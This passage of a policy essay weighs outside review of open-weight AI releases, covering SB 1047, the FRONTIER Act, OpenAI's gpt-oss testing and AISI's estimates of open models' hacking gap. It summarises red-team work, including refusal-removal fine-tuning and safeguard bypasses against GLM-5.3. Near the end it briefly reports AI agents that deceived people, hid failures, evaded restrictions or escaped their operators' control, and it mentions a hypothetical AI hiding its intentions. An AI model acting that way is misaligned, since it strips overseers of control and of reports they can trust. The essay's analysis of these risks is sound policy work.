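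The bill's rules on modified models mattered most for open weights. The developer had to consider what others might do with the model after fine-tuning it, and remained responsible for those versions unless someone had used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and spent more than $10 million on the changes. That compute threshold is about four-fifths of the computation used to train the 405-billion-parameter model above, so in practice the original developer would have been responsible for nearly every modification. Lawmakers made one concession to openness by requiring the developer to be able to shut down only the copies it still controlled.

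Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The calculations above support him on this point, since the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have exempted even Meta's 405-billion-parameter model. But this is a reason to choose a better trigger, and he could have given it without objecting to the duty not to release dangerous models.

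NTIA had taken a more cautious position two months earlier. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out ever restricting them. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against benchmarks and thresholds, and then act if necessary, possibly by restricting access to models. One idea was to measure how long open models take to match the leading closed ones, so that officials could use today's closed models as a warning of what people will soon be able to download. NTIA acknowledged that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after someone had built or released a dangerous model. That could be too late if the model's weights were already public. The plan also depended on the government's willingness to carry it out, and in January 2025 President Trump rescinded the order under which NTIA had written it.

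#### What outside reviewers changed at OpenAI

OpenAI carried out much of the testing procedure voluntarily before it published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. To simulate a well-equipped attacker, its researchers trained the model to stop refusing, then trained it further on biological tasks with access to web search, and separately on hacking exercises. The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below "High", its level for serious biological or cyber danger. OpenAI therefore concluded that gpt-oss was also below High. It also found that the model might add slightly to the biological abilities available from other open-weight models.

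This is a far better test than asking the finished model dangerous questions and counting its refusals. It still depended on OpenAI's choice of tasks and training data, and it could not include techniques invented later. OpenAI therefore asked outsiders to criticise the method: METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and SecureBio, whose researchers had stripped the safeguards from Llama 2 two years earlier. By OpenAI's count, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and the company acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they marked as highly urgent. For example, it added training data on fixing faulty laboratory procedures and ran a new test of that skill.

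The reviewers improved the evidence, but OpenAI chose which advice to follow and whether to release the model. Most laws with compute thresholds would not have required this review. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the larger gpt-oss model took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth of the threshold in SB 1047.

A less careful company can skip the exercise altogether. *Beyond the Binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, pointed out that one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. Its example of weak accountability was Meta, which had published advanced models without any public assessment against its own safety framework. The think tank wanted developers to release a model openly only if they had credible evidence that its risks could be managed. Safety institutes and other experts would define the thresholds,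 and governments would enforce the rules. Outsiders would then have a say in the standard itself, which OpenAI's reviewers did not have.

#### The FRONTIER Act

If a company has been selling access to a model and then releases the weights, the bill by Obernolte and Trahan counts this as a "substantial modification" when the release calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The company must then publish a report on the model, but it may publish the report and the weights at the same time, and it doesn't need anyone's permission to release them.

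Other duties depend on company size, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to follow a published safety framework and pay for a yearly outside audit. Only a "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, would have to hire a private verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would report at least every six months and would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could then suspend the model.

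This could stop a release, but only if the verifier identified the danger before the weights were published. An order issued a week later would bind the developer but would not remove copies already downloaded. A smaller company that published the weights of a frontier model would have no verifier. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, similarly complains that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events.

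Another weakness of the computation threshold is that the bill would let officials raise it from 10²⁶ FLOP but not lower it. They would have to take better algorithms into account, yet better algorithms allow a dangerous model to be trained with less computation and so stay below the threshold.

Congress has not passed the bill. It was introduced on 23 July and is pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the bill to go through a drafting session in September, with new language on containing models after the Hugging Face incident. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on 17 September that none of the AI bills approved by committees had reached the House floor. The bill will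 lapse if it does not become law before this Congress ends in January 2027.

#### The White House framework and mandatory tests

The Trump administration has an actual capability threshold, but it is secret. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told the Treasury and two security agencies to devise a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities and to set the level at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Developers can then voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a covered model before releasing it. The order disclaims any authority to require licences or advance clearance, as Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* explains, so officials who find something alarming can only try to persuade the company.

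In early August the administration showed companies a framework that covered only closed models. It expressly said that nothing in it restricts open models once developers have released them, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). This left out the models for which a review before release matters most. Officials seem to have seen the problem, since they told companies at the same meeting that they might add open-weight models, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). About a week later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026), citing Wired, described plans to include them once they reached frontier-level capabilities. The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so it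 is hard for outsiders to know whether officials made the change.

Others want to make testing compulsory. In 2025 Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who had written to Zuckerberg about the LLaMA leak, introduced S. 2938. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the bill would set up an evaluation programme in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Nobody could deploy such a model without complying with the programme's rules, and releasing an open-source system would count as deployment. The bill would require developers to take part in testing but not to pass a test, yet it is still much closer to the drug and aircraft approval Elmore had in mind than anything in the White House framework.

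In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress to require developers to disclose their testing methods and risk-reduction plans before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In 2026 the company went further and called for mandatory tests of both open and closed models. This call has no legal force. Anthropic keeps its leading models closed, so it would lose less than Meta from a strict test for open weights.

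A mandatory test also needs people able to run it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on plans for a federal scheme, warned that the evaluation methods and certified assessors do not yet exist and will take years to develop. The institute's main worry was that Congress could override state AI laws at once and leave nothing in their place until the federal tests were ready. The FRONTIER Act would override state rules on audits and catastrophic risk, including those in the law California passed after the veto of SB 1047.

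## Do the evidence and the objections support outside review?

In 2024, MIRI gave the NTIA a rough estimate that open-weight models were two years behind the best closed ones. A gap that long would leave plenty of time to study a dangerous ability in a closed model before it appeared in a model anyone could download. In hacking, where the measurements are best, the gap is now a matter of months.

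### How dangerous are open models now?

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the gap between open and closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It matched each leading open model with a closed model that did about equally well, then compared their release dates. AISI used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, which ranged in difficulty from suitable for a technically minded novice to requiring an expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February, which puts GLM-5.2 four months behind. V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was five months behind.

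The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, a closed model released a little under seven months earlier. AISI gave this result less weight because it has only a few such networks. The networks also have no defenders, so the test can't show how a model would do against a well-guarded company.

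Together the tests indicate a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for the open models of early and mid-2025. AISI thought it had slightly underrated the open models because it made no special effort to elicit their full abilities. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, also rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability as comparable to that of Opus 4.6. The open models would also cost an attacker less. AISI put a full run on the simulated network at about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

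AISI warned that these figures could not predict whether open models would match the jump in hacking ability that some closed models made in April. Anthropic gave one of those closed models, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected defenders so that they could repair their software first. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported Anthropic's tests of the new model. According to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, the model built a working attack on a software flaw in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), and Mythos Preview did so in 56 (14%). If the attempts were independent, this difference could easily be due to chance. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the release significantly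 increased what malicious hackers could do, though they conceded that it would also help defenders.

Anthropic sells access to closed models and loses business to free competitors of similar quality, so its report needs outside support, and it has some. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and put it around four months behind the leading American systems. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 refused none of its offensive tasks and completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. Irregular's results and AISI's both suggest that open models are closer to the frontier at writing a single attack than at carrying out a long one.

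*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested that the alarm might exceed the threat, based on tests of Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program in 41 exercises, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in 20 on average. The difference is large, but the result is dated and comes from a weaker model. Even Kimi K3 completed a 32-step network attack once in ten tries.

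Tests can't show whether anyone has used these abilities to do serious damage. On 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, found no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3. He thought this weakened the case for a ban, according to Blanco. By the end of the month he was less sure. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) described a rush of critical software flaws that people had begun to call "Black October". The flaws are poor evidence about open weights in particular, since defenders using closed models also find and disclose flaws. A month without a known attack is weak evidence too, because victims often discover a break-in late and rarely learn which model the intruder used.

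### Marginal risk and the dispute over biological weapons

Defenders of open models usually answer such findings by pointing to marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what people could already do. Suppose 10% of novices can complete some harmful task with a search engine, 12% with a closed model and 15% with a new open one. The open model then adds three percentage points, and reporting only the 15% greatly overstates its effect.

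An early experiment on biological weapons, which SecureBio ran with Llama 2 in 2023, had no comparison group using only the internet, so it could not show what the model had added. In January 2024 the research institute RAND reported an exercise in which some teams planned a biological attack using only the internet and others also had a language model. The plans made with a model were not significantly more workable.

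The models of that time were much weaker than today's. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models now outperform scientists with doctorates at writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment has failed. This finding covers leading models in general, but the report put open models only four to eight months behind. Knowing what to do is still different from doing it. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site had 153 novices attempt laboratory work resembling the steps for making a virus. About 5% of those with access to language models finished the whole sequence, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet. So few people finished that the trial could have missed a modest effect, and the group with models did somewhat better on most of the separate tasks.

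The evidence is strongest for hacking and weakest for biological weapons, where the possible harm is greatest. A reviewer assessing biological risk in late 2026 would have to decide knowing that models pass the written tests but novices mostly fail in the laboratory.

Marginal risk is the right measure for judging one release, but a regulator who used only that measure could approve a series of open models, each slightly more dangerous than the last. After ten such releases, the public could have a model that nobody would have approved in a single step. OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss partly on the grounds that it added little to other open models. A reviewer could guard against this gradual increase in risk by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do with the tools of 2024.

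### What would restrictions cost?

The companies' open letter of 24 July 2026, which Microsoft organised, eventually had 235 signatories (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The signatories argued that closed models are not safe just because they are closed, since people can break into or misuse them and they can fail in ways that outsiders can't see. They said that relying on a few closed models creates "a small number of single points of failure" and leaves critical technology with a handful of companies. They also said that open models let many researchers look for weaknesses and develop safeguards.

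Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute says the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power (Newsroom America, *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk*, 2026). That worry gained some support in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreigner use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even one living in the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all its customers (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). A company running an open-weight model on its own machines would have kept access to it.

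This is a good argument against a broad ban. It is weaker against a review that approves most models, because people would still have plenty of open models to run. But a government that can refuse a release for safety reasons could also refuse one for political reasons. Limiting the review to a short list of dangers and allowing appeals would reduce that risk but not remove it.

Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, but that people could misuse powerful ones for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He also doubted that openness favours defenders. The record of Mythos Preview partly supports his doubt. Defenders with exclusive access to it found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to Fasano and colleagues, and a head start helps a lot when a repair takes weeks to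 reach every user. If Anthropic had published the weights in April, attackers would have started looking for vulnerabilities on the same day as defenders.

Z.ai answers that such schemes leave out most defenders. Baptista and Chen reported its argument that small security teams and the volunteers who maintain open-source software should have advanced tools too. Z.ai has a point, since much of the world's software depends on people whom no company would think to invite. But its launch suggests a compromise. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks for extra safety testing, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. Two weeks is short compared with the months that Anthropic's partners had. A longer delay, with more people invited, would keep much of the benefit to defenders.

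Safety research is harder to replace because some of it requires the weights themselves. AISI says its Model Transparency team depends on open models for part of its work. The government-funded access that MIRI suggested would cover some studies, but an outsider would need permission for each, and a company might be slow to grant it to a critic. Most such research can probably use models that would pass a review. The research lost would be studies of dangerous abilities, which reviewers most need to understand.

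The companies in this debate have commercial interests at stake. Nvidia, which signed the letter, sells the chips that people need to run open models, and Anthropic sells an alternative to those models. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complained that self-interest on every side had kept the discussion shallow.

### Can national rules reach Chinese developers?

An American review board would have had no authority over GLM-5.3. Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek make the strongest open models, and none of them needs American permission to publish. If only American companies had to undergo review, people who wanted a dangerous model could download a Chinese one, and the main effect of the rule would be to shift the market to Chinese developers. I think this is the most serious practical objection to a national scheme.

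 This objection weakens the case for acting alone, and it is also why PauseAI and MIRI both want an international agreement.

Export controls can solve part of the problem. Khawam argues that they still work at the right chokepoints, but that developers lose control of the weights once they publish them. The June directive shows how tightly a government can restrict a model that runs on a company's own servers. A licence requirement could in principle also stop an American company from publishing weights. Neither measure would affect weights already on thousands of private machines, or those that a Chinese company uploads in Beijing.

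Governments can also try to slow foreign developers earlier, by restricting the chips they train on. Amodei wants a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a competitor's model. According to Willison, the signatories of the July letter defended distillation as a widely used and legitimate technique. Stopping large-scale distillation might lengthen the gap between closed and open models, which would give defenders more time, but it would not establish which weights are safe to publish.

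China may impose limits for its own reasons. Sequoia Capital, an investment firm, cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities had discussed restricting overseas access to advanced models, including unreleased ones. Z.ai's two-week delay suggests that Chinese companies also respond to safety concerns, although Anthropic's testers got past the safeguards so easily that the delay seems to have achieved little. If the US and Chinese governments both wanted to keep certain weights private, even for different reasons, a shared standard would be easier to reach than a halt to training.

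### Should advocates wait for the first disaster?

Scott Alexander argues for waiting on political grounds. In Astral Codex Ten he writes that the public would much rather react to a threat than prepare for one, citing the attacks of 11 September 2001, COVID and the Hugging Face incident. Campaigning for early action therefore takes a lot of effort and usually fails. He would save it for dangers where acting after the first harm would be too late, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it was ready to win.

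He thinks criminal hacking is different, because if criminals use open models to cause billions of dollars of damage, governments will panic and ban the models long before the internet collapses. Biological attacks worry him more, but most people who attempt them are bad at it, and the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups is zero. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and he expects the first small AI-assisted attack to kill a few people and lead governments to ban open models.

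Alexander concedes a strong counterargument. Biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no attempts while AI still helps only a little, so the first warning could be a catastrophe. He replies that AI will probably make attempts more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking alone should get people's attention.

A larger gap in his argument is that nobody can undo a release, as Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, has argued for years. A ban after the first attack would stop the next model, but the one the attacker used would still be on private machines, along with every model published before it. AISI likewise calls the risk from releasing highly capable hacking models "persistent and irreversible". This may be tolerable for hacking, since defenders can repair the flaws that an old model can exploit, but protecting people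 against a new pathogen takes much longer.

Events have also moved faster than Alexander allowed for. He wrote in August that the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 the same month. He counts on closed models being about six months ahead, so that people can learn of dangers from them and use them to prepare. AISI's latest estimated range for that lead still includes six months, but the lead is shrinking.

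He opposes spending political capital on a ban, but he doesn't object to otherwise good policies that also hinder open weights, provided that their supporters admit this effect. Mandatory testing of all frontier models, open and closed, could be one such policy. It would take less political capital than a ban, and would give a government tests and trained staff to use if the first disaster happened.

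### Is the closed frontier the more urgent danger?

Some people who worry about AI think the dispute distracts from the companies with the strongest systems. In November 2026, one writer from the safety camp, who works for a company that serves open models and so has a stake in the matter, argued that unreleased frontier systems are the more urgent danger. Alexander had made a related point in August, writing that nobody yet knows how to align AI and that it is therefore wrong to imagine that the big companies have things under control and hobbyists will ruin it.

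The record of incidents supports outside review. Reuters identified at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, hid failures or tried to get around restrictions, according to AsiaOne. But it found no evidence that any had escaped its operators' control on its own, as agents at American companies have. People at those companies are also worried. By Willison's count, 1,324 employees of frontier companies signed the July letter asking for ways to pace AI development, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

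This is a good reason for anyone who mainly fears losing control of AI to put oversight of training and internal use ahead of oversight of releases. It is a much weaker reason for someone who fears criminals and terrorists, who can't use a model that a company keeps to itself but can download GLM-5.3 today. The two dangers are also connected, because open models have been matching the hacking abilities of closed ones within months. Inspectors who examined a closed model during its development would learn which abilities to look for in the next open model.
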